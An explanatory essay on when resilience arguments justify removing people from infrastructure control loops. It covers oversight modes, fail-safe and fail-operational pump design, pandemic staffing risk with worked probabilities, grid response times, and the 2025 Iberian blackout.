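# When resilience arguments justify removing humans from control loops

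## What does it mean to remove a human from a control loop?

Power grids, chemical plants, data centres and some weapons contain equipment that measures something, works out a response and carries it out, with or without a person taking part. Engineers have been removing people from that cycle for decades, mostly to gain speed, cut costs or protect workers. Resilience is another reason. A system that cannot run without people stops when they fall ill, die, lose contact with the site or react too slowly. On this argument, a designer who wants a service to survive should make it depend on people as little as possible. The objection is that operators, the people who watch a system and can change what it does, do more than keep it running. They also notice when it is doing the wrong thing, refuse to carry out an order, or switch it off. A design that no longer needs operators to keep the system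 running may leave them no way to do these other things.

Much of the disagreement arises because "removing the human" can mean several quite different changes to a system, some of them nearly harmless.

### Loops and layers

A home thermostat is the usual example of a control loop. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the temperature the householder chose (the set point) and turns the heating on or off. As the room warms or cools, the thermostat measures again and the cycle repeats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the industrial version in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, which is programmable equipment that monitors or moves physical things. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which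 changes the physical process.

The thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's help, even while the household is asleep, although the householder chose the set point and can turn the whole system off at the wall. NIST also gives the opposite example, a server room where the heat sensor isn't connected to any cooling unit. The sensor's reading goes to a control centre, where staff see it and start an auxiliary air conditioner. The physical job is much the same, but a person does the controller's part, and the room overheats if nobody is watching the screen.

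Real installations stack control loops so that the output of one becomes the set point of the next. In chemical plants, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), a regulatory layer at the bottom acts on the equipment within seconds and absorbs fast disturbances. Above it is a supervisory controller that uses a model of the plant, the next layer up is an optimiser that picks the most economical operating point, and planning and scheduling are at the top. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) instead divides the stack into a real-time layer that works in seconds to minutes, a middle layer that takes minutes to hours, and an offline layer that does its heavy computing before operation begins.

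Four layers are enough to describe the control of infrastructure in general, though the exact number is partly a matter of taste. Protection acts in thousandths of a second, as when a relay detects a fault current and opens a breaker. Regulation holds a voltage, pressure or flow near its target from one second to the next. Supervision sets those targets and selects which machines run, over minutes and hours. Strategy defines what the system is for, how much risk its owners accept and which customers lose supply first in a shortage.

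People have a different role at each layer of control. NIST warns that humans may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, but in the same list of design factors it calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. Both can be true because a power station contains some loops that are too fast for people to control reliably and others that need human oversight. Asking whether the station has a human in the loop is therefore useful only if the question specifies which loop.

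### In, on, out of, and in command

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. The modes apply equally well to older automation.

| Mode | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Use suggested by Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action beforehand | No action follows | Restoring service after a failure |
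| Human on the loop | Watches, and can override | The action goes ahead | Steady running, predictive maintenance |
| Human out of the loop | Neither approves nor supervises | The action goes ahead | Balancing load within milliseconds |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds | The system acts within the limits last set | Crisis management, disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen expect one installation to use several of these modes at once, or to switch between them. They call the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop crucial. To explain why, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. They point to a well-known numbered scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and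 then acts. Although the levels are adjacent, the human's silence blocks the action at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

This reversal matters more for resilience than anything else in the table. If an operator collapses at the desk, a system with a human in the loop halts at its next decision, while a system with a human on the loop keeps running. The second system now has its human out of the loop, even though its software hasn't changed. Moving from approval to supervision therefore improves continuity partly by letting the system run with no supervisor.

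A mode that involves humans more does not necessarily give better oversight. Someone who must approve every decision, and does so without looking, is in the loop but oversees nothing; Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. The term "in command" is also ambiguous. Sharma and Pursiainen use it for the person who writes the rules. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU guidance from 2019, uses it for the person with the final say, even while the AI is acting autonomously. A grid manager who last spring wrote the rules for cutting off customers, but cannot reach the breakers tonight, is in command only in the first sense.

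Writing a system's rules can still be a form of control. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any driver to correct. A person can adjust beforehand how sensitive the braking is, or at what distance it triggers. Baum and Laux count this as control only if the person can inspect how the system has behaved and revise the limits, and they regard a choice that nobody can revisit as just design.

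Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the person's feedback helps to train the model. Only the weapons usage clearly describes a gate, where the system cannot take a consequential action until a person approves it.

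Engineers also have practical reasons for choosing between modes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval for discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends supervision where people may be too slow, and full autonomy where regular communication is impossible. The general trend is away from approval. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners agreed that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One practitioner strongly supported human in the loop for the energy industry but still looked forward to when "we can incrementally release the human", once confidence in the system had grown.

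### Three removals

Removing a human from a control loop can mean that people no longer work on site, that they no longer make the decision, or that they can no longer stop the system. Arguments about automation often fail to distinguish these changes.

A remotely supervised site has no staff present, but a person elsewhere can still control it. Water, gas and electricity companies run scattered equipment through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. In an example layout that NIST describes, a control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, watches for alarms in between, and sends out new set points as needed. A second control centre stands by in case the first one fails. A pumping station can be dark and locked, which is called lights-out operation, while an operator many kilometres away monitors its pressure and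 can change it. A site described as "unmanned" may therefore still have a human operator in control of its equipment.

Removing a human from the decision is a separate matter, and it has little to do with distance. Many field devices, including protective relays, have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. The operator learns afterwards that a breaker has opened, and may then close it again. The driver of a self-braking car is likewise removed from the decision to brake, even while sitting in the car.

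The third removal takes away the intervention points, the places in a system where a person can in practice notice, refuse, correct or stop what it does. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so. By that standard, a company can lose its last intervention point without ever deciding to. The stop button may still be there, but the alarm that would prompt someone to press it goes to a screen nobody reads, or the link behind the button has failed. The company then still has formal authority over the system but no longer has effective control, which is the ability to change the outcome in time.

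The first removal makes the other two more tempting. Once the staff have left, the site is controlled only through the communications link, and somebody has to decide what the site should do when that link fails. NIST describes what can happen if the site shuts down: a utility loses its microwave network, and with it the ability to monitor and control; a large generating unit goes offline; a substation loses power; and the imbalance spreads into blackouts that reach refineries and water treatment works. The obvious remedy is to let the site run itself while the link is down, which takes the remote operator out of the decision for as long as the failure lasts. Whether anyone can still stop the site depends on practical matters, such as whether a crew with a key lives within driving distance.

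### One pump, two rules

Continuity means keeping a service running through a disturbance. Resilience, which Sharma and Pursiainen describe as the capacity to absorb shocks, recover and adapt, is broader. A waterworks that shuts down in a storm but supplies clean water again by morning, after a crew has found a way around the damage, fails at continuity but is fairly resilient. Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the service works properly, since a waterworks could run through the same storm while putting the wrong dose of chlorine in the water.

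A record of uninterrupted running is weak evidence of resilience, and a design without people could run with fewer interruptions yet be less resilient. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI may behave unpredictably in conditions its designers never modelled, and that people are better at reading the context and improvising in those conditions. They concede that stress and information overload also degrade human judgement there. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often AI or people fail.

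Designers also have to choose what a machine does when part of it breaks. A fail-safe design goes to a harmless state, usually by stopping, while a fail-operational design keeps working. The two can require opposite behaviour even in a single electric pump.

If a wire breaks in the control circuit of a motor that drives a factory pump, the pump stays off, which protects the motor and anyone working near it. *The Basics of Electric Fire Pump Controllers* (2000), an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, explains that industrial motor controllers follow a rule of "no start, no run" unless every sensor and interlock permits operation.

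If the same motor feeds a building's sprinklers, the controller's default becomes "start and run". External devices call for water by opening a normally closed contact, so a broken wire also starts the pump. The designer must not fit sensors that block the motor when the voltage drops or a phase of the supply is lost. Unlike most motors, fire pump motors have no overload protection, because the pump "can be sacrificed if necessary", according to EC&M's *NEC Requirements for Fire Pumps*, a note on the US electrical code.

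The right response depends on whether an unwanted stop would do more harm than an unwanted run, not on the wire itself. For a fire pump, stopping is more dangerous, because a hospital fire does far more harm than a burnt-out motor.

The US Veterans Health Administration's *Fire Protection Design Manual* (2023) requires a fire pump to start automatically when water pressure falls below a set level, but requires a person to shut it down by hand, because otherwise the pump might stop before the fire is under control. The manual adds that someone should go to the pump when the alarm sounds to check that it is working properly. EC&M also lists a rule against remote stop buttons, so the person who stops the pump has to be standing next to it. This design removes people from the decision to start the pump but keeps them in the decision to stop it, which shows that fail-operational equipment can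 be built with a point for human intervention.

Large plants combine both kinds of design. NIST describes safety systems that force a process into a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. It also says that a system whose failure would do great damage often needs to keep running on redundant controls or in a degraded state.

### What the system is supposed to survive

A promise that a system will keep running means little unless the designer says what might stop it. At least five kinds of shutdown, each with a different cause, are worth planning for.

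1. Missing staff: the machinery and the links work, but the operators are ill, evacuated or dead.
2. Cut communications: the operators are at their desks and cannot reach the site.
3. Too little time: the operators are present and connected, and the fault outruns them.
4. An attack on the controls: someone hostile can send commands that look genuine, including a command to stop.
5. A stop that people order on purpose, whether for maintenance, because the system is doing harm, or because those responsible for it have changed their minds.

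Only the third gives a reason to remove people from a decision even when they are healthy, connected and competent. A backup control room may deal with the first, and a backup link may deal with the second. Protecting against the fourth can interfere with the fifth, because leaving out the remote stop button denies it to both an intruder and a legitimate operator who is elsewhere.

Published lists of threats do not always include all five. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of disturbance that autonomous systems should withstand: natural failures of hardware and software, malicious attacks, and unexpected inputs. One of its examples is a fleet of medical delivery drones whose human operators assign tasks and refill supplies, yet the list has no category for missing staff or for a deliberate stop. The nearest entry is downtime for planned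 upgrades, which is classed as a natural failure, along with bugs and ageing. A technician who cuts the power may cause the same loss of voltage as a storm that brings down the line, so a system built to keep running through the storm will also keep running after the technician cuts the power, unless its designers have given it some way to distinguish the two.

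## Why does planning for missing staff lead to designs without staff?

A pandemic can leave a utility's equipment intact but keep the people who run it from working. Utilities have planned for this since at least 2007. Ross (2020) reports in *Game Plans* that executives from seven US power companies met to discuss the threat after an avian flu outbreak. When COVID-19 arrived, the companies' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, told them to prepare for up to 40% of employees to be ill, in quarantine or at home looking after relatives.

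The argument from missing staff to automation is short. Supplying electricity and water, which people can't do without, depends on a few specialists whom a company can't replace quickly. A single event can make many of them unavailable at once. Engineers should therefore design the service to keep running whether or not the specialists turn up.

Noorazar, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid*, make this case for power grids. They criticize contingency plans for mostly covering physical assets and ignoring employees' health. They propose using machine learning to make the grid more resilient by "decreasing the dependency on operators and increasing the automation". But most of the tools they review sort alarms, locate faults or detect intrusions, and an operator still makes the decisions. They judged the grid too complex to run without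 any human intervention, so their argument supports reducing the number of operators but not removing them all.

The data-centre industry went further. Schneider Electric's *Why Every Data Center in the Future Will Be “Lights Out”*, a blog post from a company that sells remote-management software, said the pandemic had "exposed the need" for unstaffed sites. In Data Center Frontier's *The Pandemic May Accelerate the Arrival of the Lights-Out Data Center* (2020), Jaime Leverton of the data-centre company eStruxture suggested that full automation could become the new standard, and Angie McMillin of the equipment maker Vertiv expected the pandemic to speed up the move. These statements are evidence only of what vendors wanted customers to believe.

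The data centres that vendors called "lights-out" also tended to have people in them. Schneider Electric conceded that security guards would probably stay, and proposed hiring guards with basic mechanical skills who could swap servers. Juan Font of CoreSite, another data-centre company, praised its "lights-out capabilities". Customers no longer had to visit, but Font explained that CoreSite's own technicians had staffed the buildings day and night throughout the pandemic.

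### Losing a crew at a time

The claim that vital services depend on very few people is well founded. When New York's grid operator isolated its control-room staff in 2020, only seven of them were on duty at a time, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. Those seven balanced the electricity supply for nearly 20 million people.

One worker's illness can therefore remove several people and take a generating unit offline. Power Magazine's *Power Industry Pleads for Priority COVID-19 Testing, PPE for Mission-Essential Workers* describes a power station where a control-room operator had a mild cough for 20 days before getting a test, which came back positive. The operator's two symptom-free crewmates went home for 14 days, and a generating unit went offline. At a nuclear plant, one IT security engineer's suspected infection put three colleagues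 in quarantine. Both cases come from the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), a group of utility chief executives that was asking the government for priority access to tests, so it had reason to choose alarming examples.

A hypothetical control room employs twelve operators and needs at least five available. Each is absent with probability 0.4, the upper end of the Edison Electric Institute's planning range. On average, 7.2 operators are available, which looks like a comfortable margin.

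Suppose first that absences are independent, as they would be if each operator caught the illness separately at home. The room has too few people only if eight or more are absent together, and the chance of that is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 8 to 12 absences:

P(too few) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(12−k), for k = 8 to 12, which is about 0.057, or 6%.

Now suppose the twelve work as three crews of four, and that one infection sends a whole crew home. Each crew is lost with probability 0.4. One crew isn't enough to run the room, so it fails if two or three crews are lost:

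P(too few) = 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, or 35%.

Each operator is as likely to be absent as before, and the average number available is still 7.2. The risk is six times higher only because people who work together tend to be absent at the same time. This clustering is the best reason to take the missing-staff argument seriously, and a planner who looks only at the expected number of absentees will miss it.

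### A worse pandemic than COVID-19

*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, contains the most detailed estimate of what an extreme pandemic would do to essential services. They did the study for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, together with the Oxford Biosecurity Group. They define an extreme pandemic as one whose virus spreads very easily and kills a large share of those it infects. People working indoors in such a pandemic would need reusable respirators with tighter seals or powered air supplies, because ordinary disposable masks would not protect them.

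Mulhall and colleagues compared the number of respirators the United States could find quickly with the number its vital workers would need in the first three months. They used a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and calculates the result, producing a spread of answers. They assumed that between 25% and 82% of the 55 million Americans classed as essential workers during COVID-19 were vital, and allowed one or two respirators for each person who needed the better kind.

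The model estimated that about 27 million vital workers would need 33 million respirators, with a 90% interval from 16 million to 65 million. National, military and hospital stockpiles held about 1.5 million. Adding all the respirators in factories, shops and private workplaces raised the supply to 7.1 million, roughly a fifth of the need. The intervals are wide because the inputs are rough, but even the highest estimate of supply, 12 million, is below the lowest estimate of need.

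Mulhall and colleagues also interviewed eight people: four who had managed operations in vital industries, three academics and a specialist from a non-governmental organisation. The researchers used the interviews mainly to check their ideas, and eight people are too few to represent five sectors.

They report that a single infection in a control room requires the entire shift to quarantine, so an energy company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. This is the block loss in the worked example. They took this industry claim from the ESCC's 2 April 2020 appeal for tests, which described the official guidance then in force. On 8 April, CDC's *Interim Guidance for Implementing Safety Practices for Critical Infrastructure Workers* (2020) allowed exposed workers without symptoms to stay on the job if they took extra precautions. In *CDC Relaxes Self-Isolation Guidelines for Critical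 Infrastructure Workers* (2020), the law firm Mintz described this as a relaxation of the earlier rules. The loss of a whole crew to one infection was therefore partly a result of policy. With a far deadlier virus, a government would have much less room to relax the policy, and the crew might refuse to come in anyway.

The study warns that workers could go missing, but it does not recommend replacing them. Its five priorities are to find and allocate respirators, adapt workplaces, house workers safely on site, help those most exposed to infection, and prepare to meet basic needs if infrastructure collapses. The study strongly supports the premise that staff could disappear, but it does not support the conclusion that designers should do without them.

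### What COVID-19 did to control rooms

The 40% absence did not happen, at least in the early months for which good US figures exist. Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues, in *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations*, used a monthly survey of about 54,000 households to measure the share of full-time workers who worked short weeks because of their own illness, injury or quarantine. It was 2.4% in March 2020 and 2.2% in April, close to the average for the previous five years. Among production workers, who include plant operators as well as meat packers and machinists, it reached 3.7% in April, compared with an expected 2.3%.

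If the chance of losing each crew in the example were 4% instead of 40%, the chance of having too few operators would fall from 35% to about 0.5%. The comparison slightly favors the utilities, because the survey covered only one week in each month and left out people who stayed home to care for relatives, whom the 40% figure includes. A national average also can't show whether a particular control room lost its crew. Absence was also uneven across staff. Debra Smith, chief executive of Seattle City Light, recalled in *Episode 12* of a podcast for grid operators (Sakr, 2022) that many of those who stayed home because they were high-risk were crew chiefs and other senior people with the most experience.

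Grid companies kept control-room absences low partly by going to great lengths to protect staff. The best-documented case is the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 volunteers who had tested negative moved into trailers at its two control centres on 23 March 2020 and stayed for about eight weeks. They were 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Those at the primary centre worked nights and those at the secondary centre worked days, so that an infection at one site would not reach the other. *We Have Never Done This* (Northey and Iaconangelo, 2020) reports that two local utilities would help operate the grid if both sites became infected.

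Power Magazine reported that by early April the New York Power Authority, which generates electricity, had also isolated or housed 85 workers, and the utility National Grid had done so with 200 at control centres in New York and Massachusetts. According to Sakr's interviews, BC Hydro in Canada split its line workers into pods of no more than three or four and let people from different pods mix only after a waiting period long enough to cover the virus's incubation.

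Jason Bucholtz, a manager at the Alberta grid operator, said in *Episode 13* (Sakr, 2022) that almost everyone in its control room had possibly caught COVID-19 by early 2022. He was guessing, since he had assumed his own cold was COVID-19 without taking a test. The power stayed on, but absences spread over two years are much easier to cover than the same absences in one fortnight.

The pandemic also gave the remaining operators unfamiliar work. With offices shut, daytime demand in New York fell lower than the operators had ever seen it, and they had to stop the voltage from rising too high, the reverse of their usual problem. Noorazar and colleagues admit that such a sudden change leaves machine-learning tools short of relevant data. An event that keeps operators away may therefore also create conditions the automation was not trained on, when it would be risky to have no operators in the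 control room.

During COVID-19, utilities protected control-room crews at short notice with trailers and tests, without new control systems. This doesn't show that people could run the grid through the pandemic Mulhall and colleagues fear, because COVID-19 did not seriously harm most working-age people and demand for electricity fell.

### Fewer operators or safer operators

Automation and protection both lower the chance of running short of staff, and the twelve-operator example allows a rough comparison of the two. The last two rows depend on assumptions about how well each remedy works.

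| Change to the control room | Chance of too few operators |
|---|---|
| None: three crews of four, each lost with probability 0.4 | 35% |
| Six pairs that never mix, in place of three crews | 18% |
| A fourth crew of four in reserve | 18% |
| Housing on site that cuts the chance of losing each crew to 0.1 | 3% |
| Automation that lets four operators do the work of five | 6% |

Automation does well here because the four operators it still requires happen to make up exactly one crew, so any surviving crew is enough. Good isolation does even better if it works as well as the table assumes. Full automation would bring the figure to zero because the room would need no staff, though other kinds of failure would still be possible.

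Separating crews is the easiest of these changes, but the smaller groups must be able to cover for one another, so Mulhall and colleagues recommend training workers in each other's critical tasks. Building up reserves takes longer because control-room operators need specialist training. PJM operates the grid for a large part of the eastern US. As a last resort, its *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* suggests a "dirty" control room for staff who have tested positive but feel well.

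Clean air and respirators reduce the chance that one infection becomes four. For an extreme pandemic, Mulhall and colleagues think workplaces would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as current best-practice systems provide. ALLFED notes that during COVID-19, home-made filter units filtered air as well as conventional equipment or better, at about a tenth of the cost. There are too few respirators for the whole vital workforce, but control rooms need only a tiny share of them. The study's lowest estimate keeps about 770,000 workers in the energy and water sectors, only some of whom are operators. The existing stockpile of 1.5 million respirators could in principle cover them, although hospitals and the armed forces hold most of it and would need respirators too.

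Housing people at work has drawbacks. Noorazar and colleagues argue that longer hours and isolation on site will lead operators to make more errors. In New York, the workers housed on site were volunteers, who saw their families through a gate on Thursdays. ALLFED contrasts small successes like New York's with the lockdown of a 200,000-worker iPhone factory in China, which led to protests, and concludes that housing workers at that scale would require solving ethical as well as logistical problems.

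The argument for automation begins with a service's dependence on a few specialists. Their small number also weakens the argument, because a company can test, house and equip them for far less than it would cost to protect a factory's workforce. No one could easily shelter the millions of people who drive lorries, repair power lines and process food, and automating a control room does not replace them. A nuclear plant also needs hundreds of specialists working close together to refuel it every 18 to 24 months. Until infrastructure needs no human labour, an unstaffed control room can keep a service running only until something breaks or runs out.

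Remote operation falls between the two approaches because it keeps a person in the loop but removes the shared room where crews infect each other. The ESCC told the government in 2020 that control-room work could not be done remotely, partly because of federal security rules. Two years later, Tony Martinez, a training coordinator, told Sakr that his operators could reach their supporting software and communications from a laptop if too many fell ill to cover a shift. Remote access also gives attackers a new way in, and Noorazar and colleagues warn that skeleton crews are already making attacks easier.

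The missing-staff argument is therefore strongest where absence would be long and widespread and where protection would fail. Even there, it justifies only equipment that can run unattended until relief arrives. A company could install such equipment while keeping its full staff in ordinary times and a place on site for the relief crew to work.

### The cheaper design wins either way

Companies also have a financial motive for going further than this. Operators are expensive, particularly when a control room needs them around the clock, and a design with fewer operators saves wages every year. Trailers, respirators and reserve crews only add costs. A manager who wants to save money and one who fears a pandemic can ask for the same automation, and their proposals may look identical.

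Industry accounts mention lower costs alongside better performance or reliability. McMillin expected the move to lights-out data centres to bring closer links between building and IT management systems, which would support predictive management with "better performance at lower cost". Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Issues Report on Lessons Learned from Utilities Response* (2021) summarises a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which found that many power companies had maintained reliability during the pandemic while spending less on overheads. That saving shows how an emergency measure can acquire a financial reason to become permanent, but it doesn't prove that cost was the true motive for automation, because it did not come from replacing operators with software. Bucholtz gave a non-financial reason, saying that Alberta might keep fewer people in the control room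 after the pandemic because operators had liked the quiet.

New York's grid operator, by contrast, was still paying to protect its operators two years after the trailers. Governing's *State Grid Operator Boosts Emergency Plans to Keep Lights On* reported that it had added vaccination requirements, testing and contact tracing to its emergency plans.

A company's treatment of its spare staff is better evidence of its motive than its statements about resilience. In the example, automation that lets four operators do the work of five cuts the risk from 35% to 6% if the owner keeps all three crews. If the owner dismisses two of them, there is a 40% chance of losing the only crew left, which is worse than the 35% risk before the automation. The remaining operators will also get less practice at running the system by hand. Since keeping the extra crews makes the system more resilient, the only reason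 to dismiss them is to save on wages.

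## When are grid operators too slow, and what happens when automation acts for them?

Even with a fully staffed control room, a grid can still black out if a fault spreads faster than the operators can respond. Housing and testing staff can reduce the risk from illness but can't give them more time to respond, so lack of time is a stronger reason than illness for taking people out of a decision. This reason applies to only some of the grid's control loops, which take anywhere from less than a tenth of a second to most of a day.

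### From milliseconds to hours

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a fifth of a second after it does. But a control-room operator has to notice an alarm among many others, work out what caused it, choose a response and carry it out, sometimes by telephone. This takes tens of seconds at best, and usually several minutes. The table gives typical times for the large grids of Europe and North America.

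| Loop | What it does | Typical time | Could a person do it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Disconnects a faulty line or machine | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | No |
| Frequency response | Adjusts generators when supply and demand differ | Starts within about 2 seconds, complete in about 30 | No |
| Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers when frequency falls too low | A few tenths of a second after the trigger | No, unless the shortage builds slowly |
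| Generation control | Returns frequency to its exact target | New signals every few seconds, full effect in 5 to 15 minutes | Roughly, for a while |
| Dispatch | Chooses which power stations run and how hard | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Yes |
| Restoration | Rebuilds the grid after a blackout | Hours, sometimes days | Yes |

Relays are the easy case for automation because an operator who had to approve opening the breaker would always be too late. A short circuit can draw many times the normal current and, within a fraction of a second, knock nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid.

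Frequency allows slightly more time. The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe. When one power station fails, the others at first make up the missing power from their own energy of motion, so they slow down. If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall at the rate

df/dt = (ΔP / S) × f₀ / (2H)

where ΔP is the lost power, S is the capacity of the generators running, f₀ is the normal frequency, and H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full rated output from stored energy alone. Suppose H is 4 seconds. Losing a tenth of the supply would then lower the frequency by 0.625 Hz every second, and it would reach 49 Hz, where load shedding starts in continental Europe, in 1.6 seconds. Losing a hundredth of the supply would take 16 seconds to do the same. An operator might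 just have noticed the alarm by then.

Automatic controls at power stations let more steam or water into the turbines as soon as the frequency drops. If that isn't enough, relays start cutting power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. People still decide beforehand which districts lose supply first. When a shortage builds over an hour or more, as in a heat wave, they can order the cuts themselves.

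People once controlled generation by telephoning power stations to ask for more or less output. A control room could go back to that for a time, though the frequency would be less steady. At dispatch, operators have minutes to question what the software proposes.

New kinds of customer are shifting more grid problems into the fast control loops. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes voluntary guidance from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for owners of large loads, makers of their equipment, and grid companies. NERC has seen large customers cut their demand, or make it swing rapidly, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

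### Seventy-nine seconds in Spain

The best-documented case of operators running out of time is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first driven by excessive voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's findings at greater length.

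Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth as equipment on an alternating-current grid stores it in electric and magnetic fields and releases it many times a second. This flow does no useful work, but voltage rises where the grid has too much reactive power and falls where it has too little. A long line that carries little power produces a surplus. Engineers can absorb the surplus and lower the voltage by connecting a large coil, called a shunt reactor, between the line and earth. Spanish operators switched their reactors in and out by hand.

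The day began normally, with Spain exporting about 5 GW, although voltages varied more from about 9:00. Between 12:03 and 12:22, there were two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting internal lines. Both steps reduced the load on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage, but by 12:32 it had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the normal range.

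From 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb at many points. Large wind and solar plants had just reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each MW it produces, so a 500 MW reduction removes about 100 Mvar of absorption just when the grid needs more. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced output quickly or disconnected, for reasons the panel could not establish. Rooftop solar systems also began to switch off.

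At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16 the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and over the next two seconds it lost 928 MW more across several provinces. The lost generation had been absorbing some reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused further disconnections. By 12:33:19 generators in Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and the last link, a direct-current line, stopped transmitting at 12:33:24.

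The operators had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of Spain's capacity. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and they could not switch the rest in by hand before the collapse. According to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, manual decisions and switching took too long to keep up with events.

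The system lost synchronism 79 seconds after the rise began and 22 seconds after the Granada trip. Someone who already knew what was wrong and which reactor to switch might have had time to act, but operators would have had to work that out first. They had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reported.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), put less weight on the reactors, arguing that they had worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic voltage control that generators were required to provide. A reactor is either on or off, while a generator can adjust continuously as the voltage changes. Red Eléctrica had an interest in shifting blame to the generators, but the panel's findings partly support its conclusion. Several large conventional generators reached their required reactive output less than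 75% of the time. However, the panel also found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the idle reactors were one such reserve.

Lack of time to react also explains less of the blackout if the account begins before 12:32. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in transient conditions, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted grid voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which generators could disconnect. Lack of time explains why the cascade wasn't stopped once it had begun, but the thin margin resulted from decisions that regulators had years to change.

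### What the automatic equipment did

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that automatic load shedding began as the frequency fell to 48 Hz. It worked as designed, and the panel found that it met the applicable requirements in both countries, but it could not save the grid. It was designed for a shortage of generation, in which cutting demand restores the balance. The underlying problem here was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines more lightly loaded.

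More inertia would not have made the design work either. Heavier spinning machines make frequency fall more slowly, giving other responses more time to act, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia.

Other automatic equipment drove the collapse. An overvoltage relay at a solar plant measures the voltage at one point and disconnects the plant if that voltage goes too high, which protects the owner's equipment. When many relays do this at once, the grid loses the plants that were helping to hold the voltage down. The panel found that some owners had set the threshold below the limit in the rules, and that some relays disconnected plants without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike. Several conventional generators seemed to be using the manufacturer's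 default settings for voltage support.

Those plants disconnected automatically on 28 April, at thresholds that engineers had earlier entered or left at the default. Nobody in a control room made the decision. Removing an operator from a fast control loop shifts the human decision to the people who set the equipment, and their mistakes can go unnoticed for years until a disturbance exposes many of them at once.

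The panel's voluntary recommendations say that grid operators should automate the shunt reactors and verify the settings of automatic equipment already in place. Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed proportion, and small solar systems should stay connected through brief spikes. After any unexpected disconnection in normal operation, grid companies should look for a faulty setting before it contributes to a larger failure. Load shedding should take account of rooftop solar, because cutting off a district can also cut off the power it is producing. According to the trade publication Enlit, the panel also asked for alarm settings that reflect rapid changes in voltage.

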